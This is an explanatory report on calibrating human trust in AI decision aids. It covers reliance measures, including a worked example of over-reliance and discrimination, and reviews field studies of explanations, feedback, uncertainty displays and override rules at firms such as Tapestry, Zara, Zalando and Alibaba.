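# Field studies of calibrating human trust in AI systems in real deployments

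## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to the system's reliability. It matters wherever software gives advice and a person still makes the decision, as when a doctor reads a scan alongside an AI system's finding or an official weighs a computed risk score. The advice is usually right but sometimes wrong, so workers repeat the system's mistakes if they always follow it and lose its benefit if they ignore it. Researchers have studied how to avoid both problems since the 1980s, mostly in laboratory and online experiments with students or crowd workers. Field studies, which follow real workers handling real cases, are much rarer.

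Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake, while reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's output shape what one decides or does. They often go together, but a clerk may distrust a fraud score and still act on it because office rules require it, and an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability, both overall and from case to case. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's correct outputs and rejecting its incorrect ones.

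### From Muir to Lee and See

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on industrial automation. In 1987 Bonnie Muir, who studied how people supervise machines, published a model of how users come to trust decision aids. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) traces the term to Muir's statement that a supervisor "must learn to calibrate his trust", meaning match it to the machine's trustworthiness and use the machine accordingly. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Muir's practical advice, which was to make a machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive, let users adjust the criteria by which they judge it, help them decide which tasks to hand over, and correct trust that has settled at the wrong level.

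Muir's statement contains two steps, and the second does not follow automatically from the first. Bauhs and Cooke found this in 1994 when they gave people information about an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgement. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), the information helped to calibrate users' confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Also in 1994, Lee and Moray related the use of automation to trust and to operators' confidence in themselves. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the lasting terms "misuse", for relying on automation where one should not, and "disuse", for rejecting automation that works.

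Lee and See (2004) combined these ideas in *Trust in Automation*, and most later work starts from their definitions. They were concerned with people relying on automation both too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They treated this attitude as one step in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

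They also distinguished three aspects of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between how much people trust the system and how capable it is. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a tool's accuracy fell from 95% to 60% and its users' trust barely changed, resolution would be poor. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole and over the long run.

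Specificity is the hard part of calibrating trust for someone deciding a single case. Cancro and colleagues note that a system's 99% accuracy in testing does not help a user tell whether the current case is among the 1% it gets wrong. It also does not establish that the case resembles those in the test. A worker can therefore have an accurate opinion of a system overall and still accept its individual errors.

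### Measuring reliance

The simplest thing to count is adherence, the share of recommendations that workers follow, whether or not the recommendations were right. Its mirror image is the override, a decision that departs from the recommendation. Organisations can usually read both off their records. To find out whether the reliance was appropriate, a researcher also needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or later outcome of each case, which in real work is often hard to come by. With it, three measures become available (the vertical bar stands for "given that"):

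- over-reliance = P(accept | AI wrong)
- under-reliance = P(reject | AI right)
- discrimination = P(accept | AI right) − P(accept | AI wrong)

Discrimination equals one minus the sum of the other two measures. It is 1 for a worker who accepts the AI's output whenever it is right and rejects it whenever it is wrong, and 0 for a worker who is equally likely to accept it in either case.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system gives a yes/no answer in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 900. Worker B accepts 850 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. Worker C accepts 801 of the right answers and 89 of the wrong ones. Rejecting an answer reverses it.

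| | Worker B | Worker C | Someone who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 900) | 850 | 801 | 900 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 100) | 40 | 89 | 100 |
| Adherence | 89% | 89% | 100% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 89% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 5.6% | 11% | 0% |
| Discrimination | 54 points | 0 | 0 |
| Correct final decisions | 910 | 812 | 900 |

B and C have the same adherence, with 110 overrides each. B's overrides correct 60 errors and spoil 50 right answers, so B gets ten more cases right than a person who accepts everything. C's overrides correct only 11 errors and spoil 99 right answers, which is no better than choosing at random which cases to override.

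Adherence cannot tell these two workers apart, for a simple arithmetical reason. If p is the AI's accuracy, then

adherence = p × P(accept | AI right) + (1 − p) × P(accept | AI wrong).

That is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of values give 89%. A study that reports only a rise in adherence has therefore not shown that reliance became more appropriate, because the additional outputs people accepted may have been right, wrong, or a mix of both.

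A worker who discriminates well between right and wrong outputs may still improve accuracy only slightly, or even reduce it. B is good at spotting errors but gains only one percentage point, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one and each needless override loses one right answer, while each justified one gains one. If the AI were right in 990 of 1,000 cases and B's acceptance rates stayed the same, B would correct 6 errors, spoil 55 right answers and finish with 941 right, compared with 990 for someone who never overrides. How much overriding is sensible therefore depends on the AI's accuracy as well as the worker's ability to spot errors. It also depends on the stakes, since a missed tumour and an unnecessary second scan do different amounts of harm. In tasks with more than two possible answers, a worker may also replace a wrong output with another wrong answer.

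Another objection is that accepting the AI's advice may not mean relying on it, because the worker may have already reached the same answer alone. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found that researchers disagree about how to handle this. In ten of the experiments, researchers took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view and checked only whether participants accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice in their final decisions, as the three measures above do.

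Another ten used an approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which looks at cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer. The remaining two studies used a "dominance" view, recording whether the technology helped or harmed each decision.

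These measures reflect the AI's actual influence more closely, but each person has to give a first answer before seeing the advice. That is easy to arrange in an experiment, and 20 of the 22 studies did it. In an office or a hospital ward, it requires people to do their work twice.

These terms also lack settled definitions. The formula for over-reliance that Raees and Papangelis list takes the number of correct initial answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, and divides it by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Dividing by the number of wrong AI outputs, as this section does, gives a different figure from the same data, so "30% over-reliance" can refer to different things in two studies. Nearly all of these measures are designed for recommendations that a person can accept or reject, and none of them fits well when a worker keeps half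 of an AI-written draft.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

Most research on trust in AI has not measured reliance in any of these ways. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust by questionnaire. The most common questionnaire, from 2000, has twelve statements about automation, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust. Its designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues tested this by having 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The single scale fitted the answers poorly, while a model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. Averaging all twelve items into one number therefore probably blends two attitudes.

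Even a better questionnaire would not measure reliance. Lee and See explained in 2004 that workload, lack of time, the effort of using the tool and confidence in one's own skill all affect whether trust leads to reliance. Raees and Papangelis add that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much, and may trust one highly because it tends to agree with them. They conclude that trust scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate. A questionnaire also usually yields one score for the whole system, while workers accept or reject its output case by case, so B and C in the example could give identical answers.

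Trust and accuracy also have no common unit, so a trust score of four out of five can't be called too high or too low for a system that is 90% accurate. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 calibration studies, describes three ways to address this problem.

Most often, researchers compare the trust people report in a more reliable system and a less reliable one, and call it calibrated if they trust the more reliable system more. This shows only that people can tell the systems apart; they may be overrating both. Others correlate trust with reliability as reliability changes, which is better but can miss people whose trust rises and falls too far. A third group defines the ideal behaviour in advance and measures how far people depart from it. Only 18 of the papers included a behavioural measure of this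 kind. One of them asked people to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images and let them delegate images to an automated aid. Given the aid's reliability and the payment for speed and accuracy, 18 images were too many to delegate and 10 were too few.

Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. Wischnewski and colleagues note that people may rely on automation just to reduce their workload, and Scharowski and colleagues hold that a study which records only behaviour has not measured trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment (2026)* observes that researchers nonetheless measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions. Much of the published evidence about trust is therefore evidence about adherence. For the practical question of whether workers accept good advice and reject bad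 advice, the relevant measure is how often they accept the AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Questionnaires can help explain the result but cannot replace this measure.

### What laboratories have tried

Wischnewski and colleagues found that, without help, people generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but in some studies they overrated the unreliable systems and underrated the reliable ones. People also adjusted unevenly to changes in reliability. In one experiment, users thought a system whose reliability fell from perfect to 80% was worse than one that had been 80% reliable throughout.

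Calibration interventions are changes to the tool, training, feedback or work rules that are meant to bring people's reliance on an AI system into line with its reliability.

- Explanations display the facts or reasoning behind a recommendation, so that a user can recognise a bad one.
- Confidence scores attach a degree of certainty to each output, so that a user checks the doubtful ones more carefully.
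- Forced reflection, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, obliges a user to think before accepting, for instance by committing to an answer before seeing the AI's.
- Accuracy feedback reports afterwards how often the system or the user was right, so that trust can follow the record.
- Training teaches users, before they start, what the system does well and where it fails.

The results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved reliance. Among those that had no effect, they list explanations based on examples or input features, and displays of the AI's uncertainty. Several experiments have found that explanations increase over-reliance. Wischnewski and colleagues report successes for confidence displays and running updates on reliability, but also a study in which showing the system's probabilities did not help. Some of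 this disagreement may arise because studies use the same word for different things. Cancro and colleagues compared two experiments that seemed to reach similar conclusions about "confidence" and found that in one, the word meant the system's past accuracy, and in the other, how closely the current case matched its training data.

The survey by Wischnewski and colleagues reports two findings relevant to design. In an experiment by Okamura and Yamada, users who saw a cue only when they were relying too much or too little outperformed users who saw performance information all the time. In another experiment, people over-trusted uncertainty cues that were unreliable.

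### What counts as a field study

It is uncertain how far any of this carries over to a workplace. None of the 96 papers in the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues, whose search ran to November 2022, reported a field study. Some reported online studies and others laboratory studies. Among the laboratory studies, 29 recruited students and eight explicitly recruited experts. The newer experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, published up to 2025, are not much closer to working life. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI rather than running an actual model. The tasks included classifying birds, judging hotel reviews and finding a way through a maze.

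Expertise and stakes both affect how much people rely on automated systems. At least one study in the earlier survey found experts less willing than lay users to rely on automation. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them. The rate of over-reliance among crowd workers paid a small fee is therefore a poor guide to the rate among loan officers or nurses, which could be higher or lower.

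In this report, a field study observes people doing their ordinary work on real cases, with AI output that can affect what happens to those cases. Some are field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign workers, teams or cases to different conditions. Others use natural experiments, unplanned events such as a software fault that change what workers see almost at random. Still others rely on an organisation's records and on watching people use the system. Experiments in which professionals handle realistic but invented tasks are borderline, because they involve real skill but no real consequences. Studies in which students judge sample cases, or specialists reread archived cases whose outcome can no longer change, are not field studies.

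## Company studies of explanations, feedback and stated uncertainty

Changing what users see is the simplest change a company can make to an AI tool. Researchers have studied businesses that tried showing users explanations of recommendations, feedback on results, and the uncertainty of estimates. Most measured adherence. Trials in lending come closest to measuring appropriate reliance, because researchers can later see whether borrowers repaid or defaulted.

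### Explanations

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, found that workers at a large fashion company were less willing to use a model when it was interpretable. Designers expect explanations to make workers more willing to use a model, and also better at spotting its errors. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, names the company as Tapestry, the New York group that owns Coach and Kate Spade.

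Tapestry's allocators decide how many units of each product to send to each store. For half of these decisions, they received recommendations from an interpretable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received recommendations from a machine-learning model that searched for patterns in 16 weeks of sales and accounted for promotions and holidays. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

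When the allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations and performed better with them. DeStefano and colleagues compared models that performed similarly, so the model's quality does not explain this. Brown reports that allocators who overruled the interpretable model ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and brought in less revenue.

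To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. The first of two ideas they drew from the interviews is "overconfident troubleshooting", which means rejecting a recommendation because of a mistaken belief that one understands how it was produced. An allocator who got a surprising number from the simple model would try to work out where it came from, build a story connecting the sales figures to the recommendation, and conclude that the model had missed something. Allocators had much less material for such stories when they used the machine-learning model.

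The second idea is "social proofing", or taking guidance from what respected colleagues have done. The allocators knew some of their peers had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and this reassured them when they could not judge a recommendation themselves. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a trial with customers of a large European savings bank. Customers followed investment advice more when a human adviser had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone.

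DeStefano and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement, or social proofing, and a model that allocators could not interrogate. The experiment does not isolate the effect of interpretability, because the two models also differed in their data, their complexity and what allocators knew about who had helped build them. Peer involvement might have raised acceptance of a transparent model just as much. A cleaner test would give all allocators the same model and show only some of them the explanation.

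The study measured sales as well as adherence. If overruling the simple model lowered sales, the allocators' changes did more harm than good on average, which is evidence of under-reliance. But the results do not show that allocators could tell the machine-learning model's good recommendations from its bad ones. They may have accepted more of its recommendations regardless of quality, which works as long as the model is good. If demand changed suddenly and the model began to fail, the same reluctance to question it would let its errors through. Allocators also cannot judge whether today's recommendation for a particular store is right just from knowing that a trusted colleague tested the model.

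In contrast, two experiments with loan evaluators suggest that explanations can help people choose when to override an algorithm. In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Lu studied evaluators who worked with an algorithm on real loan applications. The algorithm was highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but were more likely to override it when the factors seemed to contradict one another or did not fit the case. These overrides were much more likely to improve the decision.

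Suppose the algorithm recommends rejecting an applicant, but the factors on the screen include a long record of repaying on time. That record could give the evaluator a specific reason to look again, which the recommendation alone would not. In the experiment, the collaboration reduced rejections of qualified borrowers without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. Lu added that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

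This result is much closer to calibration than the Tapestry result. The number of overrides barely changed but their quality improved, which means the evaluators' discrimination, in the terms of the previous section, rose. A company that tracked only adherence would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

A related experiment suggests a condition for this. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang worked with a major Asian microloan company and found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information about applicants and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. Evaluators may be using what they know about an applicant to check the explanation, which they can't do if they know little. The two loan experiments share two authors and a line of business, so they are weaker evidence than two independent experiments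 would be.

The results in lending and fashion may differ because the workers learned different things about the algorithms. Loan evaluators saw reasons specific to each case, and those reasons could look odd in just the cases where the algorithm was wrong. Tapestry's allocators knew a formula that was the same every time. Knowing it gave them some sound grounds for overriding, because a three-week sales average doesn't reflect an upcoming promotion, but it also let them find fault with almost any number they disliked. This account fits both sets of results, though nobody has tested it by giving the two kinds of explanation to the same workers.

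Laboratory experiments give more reason for caution about explanations than the loan trials do. The Inclusive Design Research Centre summarizes a series of experiments in which people with a more transparent model were worse at spotting and correcting its sizeable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Transparency also made Tapestry's allocators worse at separating good outputs from bad, but they erred by correcting errors that were not there.

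In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations persuaded participants with no previous experience of AI almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Participants who had first chosen wrongly switched to the AI's correct suggestion 76.7% of the time, while those who had first chosen correctly switched to its wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time.

Seeing an AI's reasoning may also lead workers to neglect knowledge the AI lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 752 people predicted whether an employer would hire a candidate. In some rounds, participants could see how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, but the AI could not. They made their own prediction first, so they could not simply use the AI to avoid thinking. Even so, those who saw the AI's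 reasoning trusted it more and made less use of their private information. Similarly, an allocator who has heard that a nearby shop is closing has information the model lacks, and may underuse it.

In two recent tests, professionals liked explanations but did not make better or different decisions with them. Human-resources managers in *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) rated the information in a recruiting tool more highly when it came with explanations, but their decisions did not improve. Those who knew most about AI were more likely to feel that the explanations helped, yet they understood the tool less well, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of overconfidence. This resembles what came out of the interviews at Tapestry. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts who tried a prototype welcomed its explanations but did not accept significantly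 more of its suggestions or feel more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were meant to judge, so reading the explanation seems to have replaced checking the plan.

### Feedback at Zara

Managers at Zara, the Spanish clothing retailer, ignored a pricing tool that had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed seven clearance sales between 2010 and 2013. In each country one manager, with a small committee, sets the price cuts, usually every week and for hundreds of product groups. The tool forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. Zara tied managers' bonuses to revenue and expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

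Managers often did not follow the tool's price recommendations. In the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of them in the 34 countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in the 22 countries where franchisees ran them. When managers departed from a recommendation, they usually set a lower price. The median price cut recommended by the tool was zero, and the median cut chosen by managers was 19.9%.

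Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace this to an old rule of thumb. Before the tool arrived, managers cut a price when, at the current rate of sales, the stock would outlast the sale. They also cut prices to merge categories and so have fewer decisions to make. The tool maximized revenue, which can mean keeping a price high and leaving some stock unsold. Managers overrode the tool more often for slow-selling products, as they would if they were still following the old rule. Each extra week the stock was expected to last raised the probability of an override by about 0.9 percentage points in countries with company-owned stores and by about one point in franchise countries.

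Each additional price category that managers had to set raised the probability of an override by 2.6 percentage points in countries with company-owned stores, but lowered it by 1.5 points in franchise countries. Franchise managers seem to have left more of the work to the tool when they had more prices to set. Neither response is obviously related to whether the tool was right.

Zara then changed the screen twice. From the summer 2011 sale, the screen showed a revenue score, which was the clearance revenue so far as a share of what the initial stock would have sold for at regular prices. From summer 2012, it also showed, alongside that score, the manager's own score for the same products in the same week of the previous year. Every country received each change at the same time, so there was no control group.

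The researchers instead used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed:

estimated effect = (change in franchise adherence) − (change in own-store adherence)

For example, if adherence rose from 46% to 58% in franchises and from 61% to 63% in the company's own stores, the estimate would be 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points. Subtracting the own-store change is meant to remove the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as an unusual season. The estimate is right only if adherence would have changed by the same amount in both groups had the screen stayed the same.

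The first change had no detectable effect by this measure, with estimates between one and two points that were not statistically significant. After the second change, franchise adherence rose by about 9.5 points relative to own-store adherence. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers could not interpret the score until they had something to compare it with. They also argue that the increase did not come merely from a screen change reminding franchise managers that the tool existed, because the first change would have reminded them too.

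The comparison has weaknesses, which the researchers partly acknowledge. They chose the own-store managers as the comparison group because those managers had helped shape the new screen, while to the franchises it came from outside. But the own-store managers saw the new screen too, and if it raised their adherence, subtracting their change understates the effect on franchises. The estimate could also be too high, because franchises started with lower adherence and had more room to rise, and they might have been catching up anyway as they gained experience. The researchers adjusted for the number of sales in which each manager had used the tool, but this would not fully remove the problem if franchise managers learned faster than the others. They call their results on the two changes preliminary.

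Changes in adherence also varied widely around the average. After the second change, adherence rose by 15.3 points among franchise managers in the lowest quarter for earlier adherence and by about 5.5 points in the next quarter. It did not change in the third quarter and fell by 4.7 points in the top quarter. The reference point may have helped most where managers had used the tool least. Part of the pattern may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be less extreme at the next measurement. After the first change, which had no overall effect, adherence in the top quarter fell by 16 points.

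Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca measured adherence throughout and treated the recommended price as the best one. The pilot supports this assumption on average, but it cannot show that each recommendation was right. They accept that managers occasionally know about a trend or a special day that the tool does not, and in those cases a well-informed override still counts as a failure to adhere. They also could not tell whether a manager who set the recommended price was persuaded by the tool or already had that price in mind. The revenue score improved across countries alongside adherence between winter 2010 and winter 2013, which is encouraging, but those three years also brought new products, new countries and different economic conditions.

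Feedback on a tool's accuracy has had some success in laboratories, but Zara gave its managers a different kind. It told them how much money they were making, but not how well the tool's prices had done or would have done. The reference point may have worked by shifting their attention from clearing stock to earning revenue, which the tool was built to do, without changing how reliable they thought it was. Such feedback could help a company whose staff and software pursue different goals, even if the staff's trust is already well calibrated. Zara also chose to let its managers make the final decision, whereas other companies have experimented with removing the right to override.

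### Stated uncertainty for gig drivers

Stating a forecast's uncertainty could lower trust by drawing attention to possible errors, or raise it by making errors less surprising. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with 51 people who drove or delivered for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash in four American cities. The drivers entered their goals and the hours they could work, and a tool recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The estimates were averages of what other drivers had earned in the same city at the same hour a month earlier. Drivers used the tool on seven days within two weeks, decided for themselves when to work, and bore the consequences.

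The researchers randomly assigned each driver to one of four displays. After seeing their first schedule, drivers answered a short questionnaire. The table shows the resulting trust scores, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Display | Earnings estimates shown | Drivers at start | Drivers who reached day 7 | Initial trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | One figure for the week and one for each hour | 13 | 6 | 3.34 |
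| Daily | One figure for each day and one for each hour | 14 | 10 | 3.63 |
| Ranges | Low, average and high figures for the week and each hour | 12 | 7 | 4.18 |
| Ranges with hedging | The same ranges, with more cautious wording | 12 | 11 | 3.37 |

The daily display added detail but no information about uncertainty, so it tested whether extra information alone made a difference. The hedged version described what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average, instead of what "you will earn".

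Ranges raised initial trust significantly, by 0.85 points over the basic display, and the hedged wording cancelled the gain. These differences could still be due to chance, because each group had about a dozen drivers, there were several comparisons, and the p-values (0.028 and 0.037) were close to the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The evidence on repeated use is even weaker. Chen and colleagues conclude that ranges helped maintain trust and reliance over the week, but neither trend was statistically significant (p = 0.070 for trust and 0.060 for reliance). Trust rose slightly faster under the daily display than under the ranges, and that trend was significant, but the researchers dismissed it as too small to matter in practice. By the same standard, the slower rise in trust under the ranges should not count for much either.

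The study's measure of reliance was also only indirectly related to behaviour on the road. At the end of each day, drivers said whether they intended to rely on the tool more, less or about the same the next day, and the researchers counted anyone who skipped the next day's study tasks as relying less. On day 6, drivers with hedged ranges scored significantly lower on this measure than drivers with plain ranges. But 11 of the 12 drivers with hedged ranges finished the study, compared with seven of the 12 with plain ranges. Continued participation is therefore a doubtful sign of reliance, especially since drivers who finished earned a $20 bonus.

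The measure does not show whether drivers worked the recommended hours, so it does not capture even adherence. To study calibration, the researchers would also have needed to know whether those hours paid better than the alternatives. They did ask drivers each day whether their earnings had roughly matched the estimate, which gives indirect evidence about calibration. On the first day, drivers who thought the estimate was accurate trusted the tool about 0.3 points more than those who did not. By the fourth day the gap had disappeared, according to the researchers' model, while overall trust had risen. Drivers may have stopped paying attention to errors, which would be a failure of calibration, or they may have reasonably settled on a view that one bad day should not overturn. Trust and reliance were only weakly related, and some drivers consistently reported high reliance and low trust.

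Laboratory findings on uncertainty displays conflict, and Chen and colleagues propose that the effect depends on the form of the display. A driver can plan around a low and a high figure, but a chart of probabilities or a remark about the average driver is harder to use. They proposed this after seeing their results, and they interviewed only seven drivers, but some of the comments support it. All four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges liked them. One driver was puzzled by low estimates of four or five dollars an hour because he thought nobody would work for that, and the hedged wording had not led him to consider that other drivers might work differently. Another had noticed that he always earned more than the average figure, so he began to treat it as his minimum.

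## Company experiments on overriding the AI and on being watched

A company can change the rules of work without changing the AI's interface. Some firms have stopped workers from overriding the AI or rebuilt the algorithm to account for how workers tend to use it. In another experiment, an evaluator could see how often workers followed the AI.

Whether fewer overrides are better depends on why people make them. An informative override uses a worker's knowledge that the algorithm lacks, such as a fashion trend not yet visible in the sales data, and improves the decision on average. A mistaken override comes from habit, misjudgement, or a wish to save effort or look competent, and makes the decision worse on average. The two look identical in a company's records, and it is rarely possible to tell them apart from a single outcome, because a well-founded price cut can still fail through bad luck.

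### Blocking price changes at Zalando

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, algorithms set most prices and category managers can override them. Every week the software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 discount levels, then picks the discount that should bring in the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who may each handle a category as narrow as men's outdoor sportswear, can then cut the price further. Their changes affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

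*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked these changes for randomly chosen groups of similar products and kept the algorithm's price. Randomizing single products would have distorted the comparison, because a shopper who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy a similar pair instead.

The first experiment was cautiously limited to the least promising half of the managers' proposed price changes. The researchers ranked the changes by forecasting how the profit margin at the manager's price would compare with the margin at the algorithm's price. The experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and the category managers did not know about it. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and Zalando blocked every change in the treatment group,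 however promising it looked. The table shows the effect of blocking on products whose prices managers had wanted to change.

| Changes blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, lower-ranked half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all changes | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, lower-ranked half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
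| Second experiment, higher-ranked half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The higher-ranked changes were clearly worth having, since profit on those products fell by about a third without them. The case against the lower-ranked changes is weaker than it looks from the 237% figure. Part of the first experiment's sample was losing money at the managers' prices, so the percentage is calculated from a small base. The lower-ranked half in the second experiment contained the same sort of change, but blocking it had no detectable effect on profit. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to lower statistical power, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the margin of error around the 11% extends only to about 30%.

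Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut prices to clear slow-selling stock, and the benefit of an emptier warehouse may come after the experiment ends.

Some of the managers' mistakes probably came from the scale of the job. They always set one discount for all countries, while the algorithm set a different one for each. Once Zalando blocked the managers' changes, prices varied more between countries. Managers also told the researchers they distrusted the algorithm because they could not see how it worked. At Tapestry, by contrast, allocators were more likely to overrule the model they could understand.

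The good overrides are harder to explain. Category managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the data, but Huelden and colleagues favour an explanation based on the algorithm's safety limits. Zalando restricts how much the algorithm can change a price from one week to the next, in case a forecast is badly wrong. Managers can go beyond those limits. When a manager proposes a deep cut and the forecast also supports it, the company has a reason to break its own rule. If they are right, good overrides are valuable partly because they allow the company to act on what the software had already predicted.

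### Where managers know more than the tool

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested what happened when merchants at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides significantly reduced profitability overall. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products.

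This makes sense if the tool learns from past sales. A new part has little sales history, so what a merchant has heard from garages or suppliers is more useful. Once the history is long, the merchant has less to add and the same confidence does more harm. Records from another large retailer, described in *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, fit this account. Managers there improved forecasts by overriding the model selectively when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain. Their overrides could do harm when stakeholders pressured the managers or when the managers' incentives conflicted with the company's aims.

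Other overrides seem to come from a wish to stay in control. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic stock ordering, store managers delayed orders the algorithm recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. Local knowledge could justify either choice on a given day, but it is less likely to explain a habit of doing both.

Taking discretion away from managers can also backfire. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive case lists from managers or from an algorithm. The algorithm's lists lowered the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Suggested completion dates, which the researchers added to some cases at random, raised that share by about 4 points.

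### Building workers' behaviour into the algorithm

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, changed its packing algorithm to suit its packers. The original software specified which items to put in which box and in what order, and was designed to waste as little space as possible. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023) reports that about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and that packing time rose by about 50%.

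Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, separated these departures by cause. In an "information deviation", the packer knows something the algorithm does not and finds a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the packer is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction exactly, perhaps because the order contains many awkwardly shaped items. A complexity deviation falls somewhere between an informative override and an error. The packer has no better plan for using the space, but the company can learn from the deviation that an instruction which works on paper is too hard to follow at a packing table.

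The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and the new algorithm prescribed a larger box for those packages from the start. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The company may spend more on cardboard, but *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports an estimated saving of more than $2.6 million a year.

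Adherence rose here because the new algorithm's instructions were closer to what packers already did. Its prediction of which packages they would move to a larger box was fairly rough. Under the old algorithm, packers did not move about 70% of the targeted packages to a larger box, so the new one must have given many packages more room than they needed. The change was still worthwhile because a slightly oversized box costs little compared with a packer's time.

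Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, asked workers directly what they thought. The experiment took place at a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week an algorithm chose the products for each machine, then updated its estimates from the sales. According to HKUST (2023), the Hong Kong university that publicized the research, the algorithm raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average workers did not follow it. Workers had incentives to increase sales, but according to an earlier summary by HKUST (2022), they objected mainly to the extra work.

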